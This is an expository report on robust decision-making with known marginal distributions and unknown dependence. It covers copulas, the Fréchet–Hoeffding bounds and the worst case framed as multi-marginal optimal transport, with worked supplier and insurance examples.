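# Robust decisions with known marginals and unknown dependence (Fréchet ambiguity sets)

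## Known marginals, unknown dependence

A Fréchet ambiguity set, also called a Fréchet class, is the set of all joint probability distributions of several uncertain quantities that have a given marginal distribution for each quantity. It applies when we know how each quantity behaves alone but not how the quantities vary together. Researchers in insurance, finance, statistics and operations research use these sets to calculate how bad an expected result could be when only the dependence is unknown.

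A factory waits for parts from two suppliers, A and B, which deliver on time with probabilities 0.7 and 0.6. These two probabilities don't determine how likely it is that both deliver on time. If the delays are independent, the probability is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. But the suppliers may share a motorway and tend to be late on the same days, or they may compete for the same lorries, so that one is often late when the other is on time. The table gives a joint distribution for each of these three cases, and all three match the probabilities 0.7 and 0.6.

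| | Independent | Often late together | Often late by turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on time | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Only A on time | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Only B on time | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Neither on time | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

If the factory earns 100 when both parts arrive and nothing otherwise, its expected earnings are 42, 50 or 35. (The probability that both arrive can in fact be anything from 0.3 to 0.6, as the next section shows.)

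A random variable is a number whose value depends on chance. Here X₁ equals 1 if A is on time and 0 if not, and X₂ is defined the same way for B. The marginal distribution of Xᵢ is its distribution taken alone, given by Fᵢ(x) = P(Xᵢ ≤ x). The joint distribution, also called a coupling of its marginals, gives the probabilities of combinations of values through F(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(X₁ ≤ x₁, …, Xₙ ≤ xₙ). Adding up joint probabilities recovers the marginals, as 0.42 + 0.28 = 0.7 does in the table, but the marginals alone do not generally determine the joint distribution. A payoff is a function g(x₁, …, xₙ) of the realised values, and the expected payoff E[g(X₁, …, Xₙ)] is its average, weighted by the joint probabilities.

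### Copulas and Sklar's theorem

A copula is a joint distribution on [0,1]ⁿ whose marginals are all uniform. If X has a continuous distribution function F, then its percentile F(X) is uniform on [0,1], whatever F is. Replacing every variable with its percentile therefore gives a copula, which keeps the dependence between the variables but removes the information about their individual distributions.

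Sklar's theorem makes the separation exact. For every joint distribution F with marginals F₁, …, Fₙ there is a copula C such that

F(x₁, …, xₙ) = C(F₁(x₁), …, Fₙ(xₙ)) for all x₁, …, xₙ.

Conversely, substituting any copula and any marginals into the right-hand side gives a joint distribution with those marginals. If all the marginals are continuous, only one copula satisfies the equation.

When the marginals are discrete, many copulas satisfy the equation. In the factory example, F₁ takes only the values 0, 0.3 and 1, and F₂ only the values 0, 0.4 and 1, so the equation uses C at nine points. Of the nine values, only C(0.3, 0.4), the probability that neither supplier is on time, depends on the copula. The other eight are fixed because uniform marginals force C(0, v) = 0 and C(1, v) = v, and likewise in the other coordinate. Infinitely many copulas have C(0.3, 0.4) = 0.12, and each of them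 yields the independent column of the table.

Geenens (2023), in *(Re-)reading Sklar (1959)*, thinks the usual statement of the theorem hides how much this matters. In the French original, he found three theorems that together imply the modern one. The first establishes a unique function, later named the subcopula, on the grid of values that the marginals take. The second extends that function to a copula, "in general, in more than one way". Geenens argues that for discrete variables only the subcopula carries information, and because its grid depends on the marginals, dependence cannot be cleanly separated from them. This is a serious objection to fitting copulas to count data, but it does not affect a worst-case calculation. Two copulas that agree on the grid give the same joint distribution and hence the same expected payoff, so a search over all copulas considers some joint distributions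 more than once but misses none.

### The ambiguity set and its worst case

Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, define the Fréchet ambiguity set by its marginal constraints alone. In the notation used here,

Γ(F₁, …, Fₙ) = { P on ℝⁿ : P(Xᵢ ≤ x) = Fᵢ(x) for every real x and every i }.

By Sklar's theorem this is the set of joint distributions that result from combining F₁, …, Fₙ with every copula in turn.

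The set is never empty, because it always contains the joint distribution under independence, F₁(x₁) × … × Fₙ(xₙ). The probability of any event under independence therefore lies between its lowest and highest values over all copulas, as Côté and Wang (2026) point out in *The upper copula capacity*. Independence is one candidate among many and has no special standing unless there is a reason to believe in it. Prescribing the distributions of overlapping pairs could make the set empty, because those distributions can contradict one another.

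The set is also convex. If P and Q are members and λ is between 0 and 1, then under the mixture λP + (1 − λ)Q the probability that Xᵢ ≤ x is λFᵢ(x) + (1 − λ)Fᵢ(x) = Fᵢ(x), so the mixture is a member too. For instance, mixing the last two columns of the table equally gives a probability of 0.425 that both suppliers are on time. Since the expected payoff of a mixture is the same mixture of the expected payoffs, the possible values of the expected payoff over the set form an interval.

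The lower end of that interval is the worst-case expected payoff,

inf { E_P[g(X₁, …, Xₙ)] : P in Γ(F₁, …, Fₙ) },

where inf, the infimum, is the greatest lower bound. For a loss or a cost the bad direction is up, and the worst case is the supremum, the least upper bound. A loss is a payoff with its sign reversed, so one convention turns into the other: sup E[ℓ] = −inf E[−ℓ]. Much of the literature minimises costs and so writes the supremum. Distributionally robust optimisation means choosing the action whose worst-case expected payoff is highest; whether that is a rational way to choose is a separate dispute, which a later section takes up.

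Most work in distributionally robust optimization uses other ambiguity sets. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2019) sorts these mainly into moment sets, such as all distributions with a certain mean and variance, and distance sets, which contain all distributions within some distance of a reference distribution. A moment set leaves the shape of each marginal open, and a distance set has a radius that the modeller can shrink as data accumulate. A Fréchet set fixes every marginal completely but places no restriction on the dependence, and it has no radius to adjust.

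### Payoffs that dependence cannot affect

Some payoffs have no worst case to worry about. Suppose the payoff is a sum of functions of single variables, g(x₁, …, xₙ) = g₁(x₁) + … + gₙ(xₙ), and each gᵢ(Xᵢ) has a finite expectation. Expectation is additive under any joint distribution, so for every P in the set

E_P[g(X₁, …, Xₙ)] = E[g₁(X₁)] + … + E[gₙ(Xₙ)].

Each term on the right depends on only one marginal. Every distribution in the set has the same marginals, so the sum is the same for all of them. If the factory earned 50 for each part that arrived on time, its expected earnings would be 50 × 0.7 + 50 × 0.6 = 65 in every column of the table.

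Additive payoffs are also the only ones with this immunity under all marginals. To see why in the case of two variables, pick two values x and x′ of the first and two values y and y′ of the second, and start from a joint distribution that gives all four combinations positive probability. Take a small probability ε away from each of (x, y′) and (x′, y), and add ε to each of (x, y) and (x′, y′). Every single value loses ε once and gains it once, so the marginals stay as they were. The expected payoff changes by

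ε × [g(x, y) + g(x′, y′) − g(x, y′) − g(x′, y)].

The bracket measures how much the two variables interact in the payoff, and it is zero for every choice of values exactly when g is additive. For the factory that needs both parts, it equals 100 + 0 − 0 − 0 = 100. Shifting 0.08 in this way turns the independent column into the one where the suppliers are often late together, and raises expected earnings by 8, from 42 to 50.

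It helps to separate out the additive part of a payoff, because that part shifts the worst-case expected payoff by a known constant. If the factory also pays a fee of 20 for each late part, its expected fees are 20 × (0.3 + 0.4) = 14 under every dependence, so its worst-case expected payoff falls by 14.

In medical statistics, this distinction can affect whether a doctor accepts a treatment. Let X be a subject's response without the treatment and Y the response with it. The average effect E[Y − X] is additive, so the two marginals determine it. *Probability of worthwhile effect of monotone-response treatments* (Côté and Wang, 2026) gives an example with four untreated responses, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and four treated ones, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The treatment could have raised every subject's response by 1, or it could have raised one subject's from 1 to 5 and left the other three unchanged. We cannot tell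 from the data which coupling is correct. The average effect is 1 in both, but the probability that the effect exceeds 3 is zero in the first and a quarter in the second. If the response is a rise in blood pressure, a doctor might accept the drug in the first case and refuse it in the second.

Additivity also explains why the definition of the worst case needs an infimum or supremum rather than a minimum or maximum. Let U₁ and U₂ both be uniform on [0,1], with a loss of 1 whenever U₁ > U₂. A coupling can set U₂ = U₁ − 1/m whenever U₁ > 1/m, and match the lowest slice of U₁, which has probability 1/m, with the highest slice of U₂. The expected loss is then 1 − 1/m, which approaches 1 as m grows, but no coupling reaches 1. If U₁ exceeded U₂ with probability 1, U₁ − U₂ would have a positive expectation, but by additivity its expectation is ½ − ½ = 0 under every coupling. In their paper on the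 copula capacity, Côté and Wang prove that some copula attains the supremum whenever the event is a closed set, meaning one that includes its boundary.

### Why the marginals are known and the dependence is not

Marginals are often known when the dependence is not, most obviously because a joint distribution takes far more data to estimate. If we sort each of ten quantities into ten ranges, the ten marginals have 90 free probabilities in total, while the joint distribution has almost ten billion. Gao and Kleywegt note in *Data-Driven Robust Optimization with Known Marginal Distributions* that a fairly small joint sample often suffices to estimate each marginal accurately, and that the statistical tools for one dimension are better developed. Estimates of the dependence typically have low accuracy even where joint data exist, according to Liu, Liu and Teng (2025) in *Extended Convolution Bounds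 on the Fréchet Problem*.

Often the data come from separate sources. Firms may collect figures for different products separately, and the parts of a large distributed system may not share records because doing so would take too much communication. In other cases, only some of the observations are joint. Gao and Kleywegt borrow an example about delays on two nonstop flights from Los Angeles to Sydney, one daily and the other on Mondays, Wednesdays and Saturdays. Their data include delays for both flights on 20 days and for the daily flight alone on another 29. The daily flight's marginal can therefore be estimated from 49 observations, but the dependence from only 20.

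In the treatment example, by contrast, nobody can observe the same subject both treated and untreated under the same conditions, so a larger trial gives better estimates of the two marginals but never reveals a pair of responses. Here the Fréchet set closely describes what we can learn from the trial, at least until someone adds an assumption, such as that the treatment never lowers the response. The flight data are a weaker case for the set, because their twenty joint observations give some evidence about dependence, which the set ignores. Also, as Kuhn and colleagues concede, marginals estimated from samples are never known exactly. Both problems have led to refinements of the set, described later in this report.

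### Origins

Kuhn and colleagues trace the question to George Boole, who in 1854 wanted bounds on the probability of a compound event when only the probabilities of its component events were known. Maurice Fréchet derived explicit inequalities for such events in 1935, in *Généralisation du théorème des probabilités totales*. In this report's terms, both were studying the ambiguity set for variables that take only the values 0 and 1.

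Accounts differ on where the general problem begins. Liu and colleagues date it to Wassily Hoeffding's work of 1940, while Durante and Sempi (2009), in *Copula Theory*, start the history of copulas with Fréchet, who asked what can be said about the set of all two-variable distributions with two given marginals. Abe Sklar's 1959 paper introduced the word copula and the theorem now named after him, which allows the same set of copulas to be used for any choice of marginals.

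## Bounds on the probability of events

For the factory that needs both parts, the worst-case expected payoff is 100 times the lowest possible probability that both suppliers are on time. More generally, when a payoff depends only on whether an event occurs, finding the worst case means bounding that event's probability.

### All of several events, or at least one

Let A₁, …, Aₙ be events with known probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. All of them can occur only if the least likely one does, so the probability that all occur is at most the smallest pᵢ. For a lower bound it is easier to count failures. Aᵢ fails to occur with probability 1 − pᵢ, and the probability that at least one event fails is no more than the sum of these, n − (p₁ + … + pₙ). Therefore

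max{0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)} ≤ P(all occur) ≤ min{p₁, …, pₙ}.

By similar reasoning,

max{p₁, …, pₙ} ≤ P(at least one occurs) ≤ min{1, p₁ + … + pₙ}.

These are the Fréchet inequalities. If the two suppliers are on time with probabilities 0.7 and 0.6, the probability that both are on time is at least 0.7 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.3 and at most 0.6, and the probability that at least one is on time is between 0.7 and 1. The outer columns of the table show joint distributions that attain these limits.

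| | Late together as rarely as possible | Independent | Late together as often as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on time | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Only A on time | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Only B on time | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Neither on time | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.30 |

The factory's worst-case expected earnings are therefore 30, compared with 42 under independence and 60 at best.

The last column comes from a construction that works for any number of events. Let U be uniform on [0,1], and let Aᵢ occur when U ≤ pᵢ. A less likely event then occurs only when every more likely one does, so all the events occur with probability min{p₁, …, pₙ} and at least one occurs with probability max{p₁, …, pₙ}. This dependence is called comonotonic, and it attains the upper bound on the probability that all the events occur and the lower bound on the probability that at least one does.

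*Joint Exclusivity* (Mohammed, 2026) constructs events that attain both the lower bound on the probability that all n events occur and the upper bound on the probability that at least one occurs. The construction places arcs of lengths p₁, …, pₙ end to end around a circle of circumference 1, going around as many times as needed. A point on the circle is drawn uniformly at random, and Aᵢ occurs if the point lies in the i-th arc. Because the arcs follow one another without gaps, the number of arcs covering any point is the total length s = p₁ + … + pₙ, rounded down or up. If s ≤ n − 1, no point lies in all n arcs, so the events never all occur. If s > n − 1, every point lies in n − 1 or n arcs, and the average is s, so all n events occur with probability s − (n − 1). At least one event occurs with probability 1 if s ≥ 1, because the arcs cover the whole circle, and with probability s otherwise,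 because the arcs don't overlap.

Mohammed gives an insurance example in which a disaster strikes once a year on a random date. Three policies each cover eight months: January to August, September to April, and May to December. Each pays with probability 2/3, but every date falls within exactly two of the three periods, so the three never all pay. Under independence, all three would pay with probability 8/27, or about 0.30. Correlations between pairs can be a poor guide to whether all three pay together. If the two policies that pay both pay the same random amount, and that amount varies enough, the payments of any two policies are positively correlated.

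### How far independence can mislead

If each of three machine parts works with probability 0.9, the probability that all three work is between 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7 and 0.9. Independence gives 0.729, which is close to the bottom of the range. A machine that needs all three parts therefore fails with probability 0.271 under independence and at most 0.3 under any dependence, so wrongly assuming independence can understate the risk by at most 2.9 percentage points.

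Suppose instead that the parts are backups for one another, so that the machine fails only if all three do. The probability of failure is 0.1³ = 0.001 under independence and 0.1, a hundred times as much, under comonotonic dependence. Assuming independence is therefore very dangerous here, though it was nearly harmless in the previous example, which had the same marginals and the same set of possible dependences.

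Statisticians rely on the mild case when they test one hypothesis in several ways. Each test yields a p-value, a number that is uniform on [0,1] if the hypothesis is true and tends to be small if it is false. The Bonferroni correction rejects the hypothesis when at least one of n p-values is at most α/n. By the Fréchet inequality, it rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most n × α/n = α, however the tests depend on one another, and Côté and Wang point out that the worst case is exactly α. With twenty tests and α = 0.05, this probability would be 0.049 if the tests were independent, so allowing for every possible dependence raises it only slightly.

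### The Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds

For variables with general marginals, we can apply the inequalities to the events Xᵢ ≤ xᵢ, which have probabilities Fᵢ(xᵢ). Every joint distribution function F in the Fréchet ambiguity set then satisfies

max{0, F₁(x₁) + … + Fₙ(xₙ) − (n − 1)} ≤ F(x₁, …, xₙ) ≤ min{F₁(x₁), …, Fₙ(xₙ)}.

These are the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. For copulas they become W(u) ≤ C(u) ≤ M(u), where M(u) = min{u₁, …, uₙ} and W(u) = max{0, u₁ + … + uₙ − (n − 1)}. For example, two variables with continuous marginals are both below their medians with probability between 0 and ½, and the probability is ¼ if they are independent.

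The upper bound M is a copula in every dimension. If all n variables equal the same uniform U, the probability that U ≤ u₁, …, U ≤ uₙ is the probability that U is at most the smallest uᵢ, which is M(u). So comonotonic variables attain the upper bound at every point at once.

With two variables, the lower bound is also a copula. If U₁ = U and U₂ = 1 − U, then U₁ ≤ u₁ and U₂ ≤ u₂ both hold exactly when U lies between 1 − u₂ and u₁, which has probability max{0, u₁ + u₂ − 1}. Countermonotonic variables therefore attain the lower bound at every (u₁, u₂). Puccetti and Wang (2015), in *Extremal Dependence Concepts*, trace the existence of a smallest and a largest copula to Hoeffding in 1940 and Fréchet in 1951.

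With three variables this breaks down. A joint distribution function determines the probability of every box, and we can calculate what W would assign to the cube [½, 1]³, where all three variables are at least ½. By inclusion and exclusion the mass is

W(1,1,1) − W(½,1,1) − W(1,½,1) − W(1,1,½) + W(½,½,1) + W(½,1,½) + W(1,½,½) − W(½,½,½)

= 1 − 3 × ½ + 3 × 0 − 0 = −½.

A probability cannot be negative, so W is not a copula. In n dimensions the same calculation gives 1 − n/2, which becomes more negative as n grows.

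W cannot be the joint distribution function of three uniform variables. Setting one argument of W to 1 leaves the two-variable lower bound for the other two, so every pair would have to be countermonotonic. But if U₂ = 1 − U₁ and U₃ = 1 − U₁, then U₂ and U₃ are equal, so they are not countermonotonic. The halves of [0,1] show the same conflict, because countermonotonic uniform variables always lie in opposite halves, and at least two of any three numbers in the interval must share a half.

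W is still the best possible bound at each individual point. Given a point u, the circle construction gives events A₁, …, Aₙ with probabilities u₁, …, uₙ that all occur together with the smallest possible probability. Let Uᵢ be uniform on [0, uᵢ] if Aᵢ occurs and on (uᵢ, 1] otherwise. Each Uᵢ is then uniform on [0,1], and the probability that Uᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every i is exactly W(u). The resulting copula depends on u. For example, W is zero at (½,½,1), (½,1,½) and (1,½,½), and a copula can be zero at any two of these points but not at all three.

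Functions like W belong to a wider class called quasi-copulas, which share the boundary values of copulas and increase no faster than their arguments do, but can give some boxes negative mass. *The final solution of the Hitchhiker's problem #5* (2025) states that they arise naturally as pointwise bounds on sets of copulas, but that their statistical interpretation remains problematic. Treating W as the worst distribution can therefore mislead a decision-maker. For a bet that pays 1 if all three variables are above their medians, it gives an expected payoff of −½, even though the bet can never lose money. The correct worst case is 0, from the Fréchet inequality for those three events.

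Some marginals with large jumps are exceptions. Puccetti and Wang report conditions that Giorgio Dall'Aglio found in 1972 for three or more non-constant variables. The lower bound is a joint distribution if and only if the probabilities that the variables exceed their minimum values add up to at most 1, or the probabilities that they fall below their maximum values do. Continuous marginals never satisfy either condition. The three machine parts satisfy one because their failure probabilities add up to 0.3, so the failures can be mutually exclusive. A portfolio of ten insurance policies with a 15 per cent chance of a claim on each satisfies neither, as Mohammed notes, because the claim probabilities add up to 1.5.

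### The highest probability of an arbitrary event

The Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds cover events of the form "every variable is at most some level". Many events have other shapes, such as two quantities ending up close together. For any event A in [0,1]ⁿ (technically, any Borel set), Côté and Wang study its upper probability

C̄(A) = sup { C(A) : C is a copula }.

The lowest probability of A is then 1 − C̄(not A). When an event concerns variables with other marginals, A is the set of percentiles at which the event occurs.

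To prove that some copula attains the supremum when A is closed, Côté and Wang take a sequence of copulas whose probabilities for A approach the supremum. The cube is bounded, so some subsequence converges to a copula, and because A is closed, this copula gives A at least the limit of those probabilities. An open set can lose probability in the limit, because the probability can collect on its boundary. For a small α > 0, the open wedge of points with (1 − α)u₁ < u₂ < u₁ lies just below the diagonal of the square. Its upper probability is 1 for every such α, but as α shrinks to zero the wedges shrink to the empty set, which has probability 0. A slight change in the definition of an event can therefore change its worst-case probability from 1 to 0.

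The upper probability of a product set is the length of its shortest side:

C̄(A₁ × … × Aₙ) = min{ length of A₁, …, length of Aₙ }.

This is the upper Fréchet inequality for the events that Uᵢ lies in Aᵢ. The sets Aᵢ need not be intervals. For example, the highest possible probability that U₁ falls in the middle half of [0,1] and U₂ in the top or bottom tenth is 0.2. The rule also extends to groups of variables. If A concerns one group and B another, then C̄(A × B) is the smaller of C̄(A) and C̄(B).

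Côté and Wang prove that the upper probability of a convex set in two dimensions is the length of the shorter of its projections onto the two axes. A disc of diameter 0.6 inside the unit square has probability 0.28 under independence, which is its area, but probability 0.6 under some copula. A disc of diameter 1 can have probability 1, although it leaves out the corners of the square.

The upper bound follows from the product rule, because the set lies inside the rectangle formed by its two projections. The harder part of the proof is showing that a convex set can hold as much probability as the whole rectangle. Côté and Wang rescale the rectangle to the unit square, so that the set touches all four edges, and choose a point of contact on each edge. They then spread probability along the sides of the quadrilateral joining these points, and usually along one segment through its interior, with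 weights that make both marginals uniform.

Convexity is essential. Let A consist of the rectangles [0, ¾] × [0, ¼] and [¾, 1] × [¼, 1], which together project onto the whole of both axes. Every point of A has u₁ ≥ ¾ or u₂ ≤ ¼, and each of these conditions has probability ¼, so no copula can give A more than ½. The comonotonic copula gives it exactly ½. (In two dimensions the best bound from covering strips of this kind is always exact for closed sets, a consequence of Kellerer's duality, which belongs with the transport problem in the next section.)

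The event must also be convex when the variables are expressed as percentiles. For example, the event that two standard normal variables add up to at most −1 is convex in the original units, and its projection onto each axis is the whole axis. Yet it cannot have probability 1, because the sum has expectation 0 under every dependence. The rule does not apply because the event is not convex in percentiles.

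In three dimensions the rule fails even for convex sets of percentiles. Côté and Wang's example is the regular octahedron whose six corners are the centres of the faces of the unit cube, that is, the set of points with |u₁ − ½| + |u₂ − ½| + |u₃ − ½| ≤ ½. Its projection onto each axis has length 1, but no copula gives it probability 1. Suppose one did. With probability 0.2, U₃ lies in the top or bottom tenth of [0,1], and U₁ and U₂ must then both be within 0.1 of ½. Each of them is that close to ½ with probability only 0.2, so almost surely neither is that close when U₃ lies elsewhere. But with a further probability of 0.2, U₃ lies in the next tenth from the top or bottom. Then |U₁ − ½| + |U₂ − ½| ≤ 0.2, so at least one of U₁ and U₂ must be within 0.1 of ½, which is a contradiction.

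Côté and Wang use a formula for sums of uniform variables to show that the exact upper probability of the octahedron is 2/3. If the variables are independent, its probability is its volume, 1/6. The gap between the projection rule's bound and the exact upper probability can grow with the dimension. For example, the set of points in [0,1]ⁿ whose coordinates add up to at most 1 also has projections of length 1, but its upper probability is 2/n, or 0.2 for ten variables.

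### Why the worst cases of separate events do not combine

An upper probability is submodular if, for all events A and B,

C̄(A or B) + C̄(A and B) ≤ C̄(A) + C̄(B).

For a single probability distribution, P(A or B) + P(A and B) = P(A) + P(B). Upper probabilities in robust statistics often satisfy this relation with ≤ in place of =, and many standard results in that field depend on the inequality. Côté and Wang show that the upper probability over all copulas does not satisfy it. In their example, A is the event U₁ ≤ ½ and B is the event U₂ ≤ ½. Each has probability ½ under every copula, so the right-hand side is 1. The countermonotonic copula makes "A or B" certain, and the comonotonic copula gives "A and B" probability ½, so the left-hand side is 3/2.

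The inequality fails because the two events on the left reach their highest probabilities under different copulas. Suppose the factory must pay a bonus of 1 to each supplier that delivers on time, so its loss equals the number of on-time suppliers. The expected loss is the probability that at least one is on time plus the probability that both are. The highest values of these probabilities are 1 and 0.6, which add up to 1.6. But the loss is additive, so its expectation is 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3 under every dependence. Adding up the worst cases of separate events (Choquet integration, to which the discussion of rational choice returns) can thus overstate the worst-case expected loss. Finding the true value requires a single joint distribution that maximizes the expected total loss.

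## The worst case as an optimal transport problem

Finding the worst joint distribution with given marginals is mathematically the same as optimal transport, a much older problem about moving earth at the lowest cost. Optimal transport has a dual problem, which can be used to prove that no other dependence is worse than a proposed one.

### Transport between two marginals

In 1781 Gaspard Monge asked how to move a pile of soil into a hole of the same volume as cheaply as possible. One distribution describes where the soil lies, and another describes where it has to go. The cost of moving one unit from x to y is c(x, y). In Monge's version, all the soil at x goes to a single destination T(x), and we look for the map T with the lowest total cost.

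Sometimes no such map exists. *Distributionally Robust Linear and Discrete Optimization with Marginals* (Chen, Ma and colleagues) mentions the case in which all the mass lies at one point and has to be spread over a continuous range, which is impossible without splitting it. The same difficulty arises with the two suppliers. Supplier A's distribution puts probability 0.7 on "on time" and 0.3 on "late", while B's puts 0.6 and 0.4 on them. A map has to send all the mass at one point to a single destination, so no map can turn A's distribution into B's.

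Leonid Kantorovich, a Soviet mathematician and economist, allowed the mass at a point to be split among several destinations in a 1942 paper. His transport plan specifies how much mass moves from x to y for every pair (x, y). The amounts that leave x must add up to the mass at x, and the amounts that reach y must add up to the room at y. If the total mass is 1, a plan is a joint distribution with the two given marginals. Each column of the supplier tables is such a plan. The plan for independence, for example, moves a mass of 0.42 from A's "on time" pile to B's "on time" and the remaining 0.28 to B's "late".

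Every map gives a plan with the same cost, so Kantorovich's minimum is never higher than Monge's. Kantorovich's problem is also easier to solve, because the expected cost is linear in the plan and the plans form a convex set.

### Many marginals

Pass (2014), in *Multi-marginal optimal transport*, surveys the extension to n distributions. The problem is to minimise E_P[c(X₁, …, Xₙ)] over all joint distributions P with marginals F₁, …, Fₙ. This is easier to picture as forming teams with one member from each of n populations than as moving soil. The cost of a team depends on who is in it.

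The joint distributions allowed in this problem are exactly the members of the Fréchet ambiguity set Γ(F₁, …, Fₙ), as Kuhn and colleagues point out. Replacing the cost c with the payoff g turns the minimum transport cost into the worst-case expected payoff. *Distributionally robust optimization with polynomial densities* (2018) calls the search for the worst copula a Fréchet problem.

A shipper has to carry out the optimal plan, so much of transport theory is about whether the plan is unique and whether it follows a map. Pass reports that both are true for two marginals under mild conditions. With three or more, the answer depends delicately on the cost function, and there can be many optimal plans, some of them spread over sets of higher dimension. This matters less to a decision-maker who only wants to know the lowest possible expected payoff, because all the worst-case joint distributions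 give the same value.

The decision-maker also has a choice to make before the transport problem begins. If action a yields the payoff g(a, x₁, …, xₙ), the full problem is

sup over a of inf over P in Γ(F₁, …, Fₙ) of E_P[g(a, X₁, …, Xₙ)].

Kuhn and colleagues describe problems of this form as a game against a fictitious adversary, who picks the joint distribution after seeing the action. Chen and colleagues give the example of a clinic setting appointment times. The clinic knows the distribution of each patient's consultation time but not how these times vary together. For a given schedule, the worst-case expected total of waiting time and overtime is the value of a transport problem, and the clinic wants the schedule that minimizes this value. The rest of this section keeps the action fixed.

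### The linear program

If each of the n variables takes N values, we can write the worst case as a finite linear program. Let p(x) be the probability of the combination x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and let mᵢ(v) be the given probability that Xᵢ = v. The program is

minimise Σ g(x) p(x), summed over all combinations x,

subject to Σ p(x) = mᵢ(v), summed over the combinations with xᵢ = v, for every i and every value v,

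and p(x) ≥ 0 for every x.

The linear program has Nⁿ unknowns and nN marginal constraints, but some optimal solution gives positive probability to at most nN − n + 1 combinations, called its atoms. Altschuler and Boix-Adserà (2020) give a short proof in *Polynomial-time algorithms for Multimarginal Optimal Transport problems with structure*. The program has an optimal solution at a vertex of the feasible set, and a vertex has no more positive entries than there are independent equations. For each of the n variables, adding up its N equations gives the same statement, that the total probability is 1, so n − 1 of the equations are redundant.

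For two suppliers the limit is 4 − 2 + 1 = 3 atoms. The two extreme joint distributions for the suppliers each have three, whereas independence has four. With ten variables of ten values each, the program has 10¹⁰ unknowns and 100 constraints, yet some worst joint distribution uses at most 91 of the ten billion combinations. Altschuler and Boix-Adserà put the practical limit of general-purpose methods at about this size. (Faster algorithms exist for payoffs with special structure, as a later section explains.)

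Worst cases are similarly concentrated when the variables are continuous. Côté and Wang prove that, for any closed event in two or more dimensions, some copula that maximises the event's probability puts all its mass on a set of zero volume. A decision-maker may find such a copula implausible, since real quantities usually have some noise of their own. But ruling out these copulas wouldn't improve the worst case if the payoff is bounded and continuous. If we divide the cube into small enough cells and spread each cell's probability evenly within it, we get a copula that has a density and an expected payoff as close to the worst case as we like.

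### Dual functions

To find a lower bound on the expected payoff, attach a number φᵢ(v) to each marginal constraint. For every p that satisfies the constraints,

Σ g(x) p(x) = E[φ₁(X₁)] + … + E[φₙ(Xₙ)] + Σ [g(x) − φ₁(x₁) − … − φₙ(xₙ)] p(x).

If the bracket is never negative, the last sum is at least zero, and the expectations before it are a lower bound on the expected payoff. The best such bound is the value of the dual problem:

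maximise E[φ₁(X₁)] + … + E[φₙ(Xₙ)]

subject to φ₁(x₁) + … + φₙ(xₙ) ≤ g(x₁, …, xₙ) for every (x₁, …, xₙ).

The functions φ₁, …, φₙ are called dual functions. They give a bound for continuous variables too, provided that their expectations are finite. For every P in the ambiguity set,

E_P[g(X₁, …, Xₙ)] ≥ E_P[φ₁(X₁) + … + φₙ(Xₙ)], because the sum never exceeds the payoff,

= E[φ₁(X₁)] + … + E[φₙ(Xₙ)], because expectation is additive.

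The expectation of an additive function depends only on the marginals, so any additive function that never exceeds the payoff g gives a lower bound on the worst-case expectation of g. This is weak duality. The dual problem is to maximise that bound over all such functions. For a loss, we instead minimise the expectation of an additive function that is at least the loss everywhere.

In the soil problem, Kuhn and colleagues interpret the dual functions as prices. A haulage firm offers to buy the soil where it lies and sell it where it is needed. To win the business, it must set its prices so that the difference between them never exceeds the owner's cost of moving the soil. The highest profit it can make in this way equals the lowest transport cost.

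For the suppliers, let z₁ and z₂ equal 1 if A and B respectively are on time and 0 if not. The payoff z₁z₂ equals 1 if both are on time. The dual functions φ₁(z₁) = z₁ and φ₂(z₂) = z₂ − 1 add up to z₁ + z₂ − 1, which never exceeds it:

| | Payoff z₁z₂ | z₁ + z₂ − 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on time | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only A on time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only B on time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither on time | 0 | −1 | 1 |

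The expectation of z₁ + z₂ − 1 is 0.7 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.3, so both suppliers are on time with probability at least 0.3 under every dependence. One of the joint distributions in the previous section attains 0.3, so this bound is the best possible. The last column also shows that the probability that both are on time always exceeds this minimum by the probability that neither is. Under independence, for example, 0.42 = 0.30 + 0.12.

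The constraint on dual functions involves only the payoff, so the functions remain valid when the marginals change. If A were on time with probability 0.65, the same functions would immediately give a lower bound of 0.25. But they may no longer be the best choice. For probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4, they give −0.3, while dual functions that are zero everywhere give the correct worst case, 0. The larger of the two bounds is max{0, p₁ + p₂ − 1}, the lower Fréchet bound.

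With n events, every function of a single zᵢ is linear, so the dual functions add up to y₀ + y₁z₁ + … + yₙzₙ. The dual then has n + 1 unknowns, compared with the primal's 2ⁿ joint probabilities, but it still has 2ⁿ inequalities. Chen and colleagues start from this form to study payoffs that are the optimal values of linear programs, which a later section covers.

### Testing a proposed worst case

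Suppose we suspect that a certain joint distribution P is the worst. For any dual functions, the amount by which its expected payoff exceeds their bound is

E_P[g(X₁, …, Xₙ) − φ₁(X₁) − … − φₙ(Xₙ)].

This is zero exactly when the dual functions add up to the payoff with probability 1 under P. So P is a worst case if some dual functions add up to the payoff wherever P puts its probability and never exceed it in total elsewhere. This condition is called complementary slackness. Conversely, if the best dual functions exist and their bound equals the worst-case expected payoff, they add up to the payoff with probability 1 under every worst-case joint distribution. *Complete Duality for Martingale Optimal Transport on the Line* (2015) states the result for two variables as the existence of a single set such that a coupling is optimal if and only if it is concentrated on that set.

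As an example, let the payoff be the product U₁U₂ of two variables that are uniform on [0,1]. Its expectation is 1/4 under independence, and a natural guess is that the countermonotonic copula, with U₂ = 1 − U₁, is the worst. Since (u₁ + u₂ − 1)² ≥ 0, we have

u₁u₂ ≥ (u₁ − u₁²/2 − 1/4) + (u₂ − u₂²/2 − 1/4),

with equality exactly when u₁ + u₂ = 1. The countermonotonic copula puts all its probability on that line, so the guess is right, and the worst-case expected payoff is 1/6. It is also the only worst copula here, because any other puts some probability off the line. The next section explains which payoffs have worst copulas that we can write down like this.

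The test is useful even when a candidate fails it. If the expected difference is 0.01, no dependence can give an expected payoff more than 0.01 below the candidate's.

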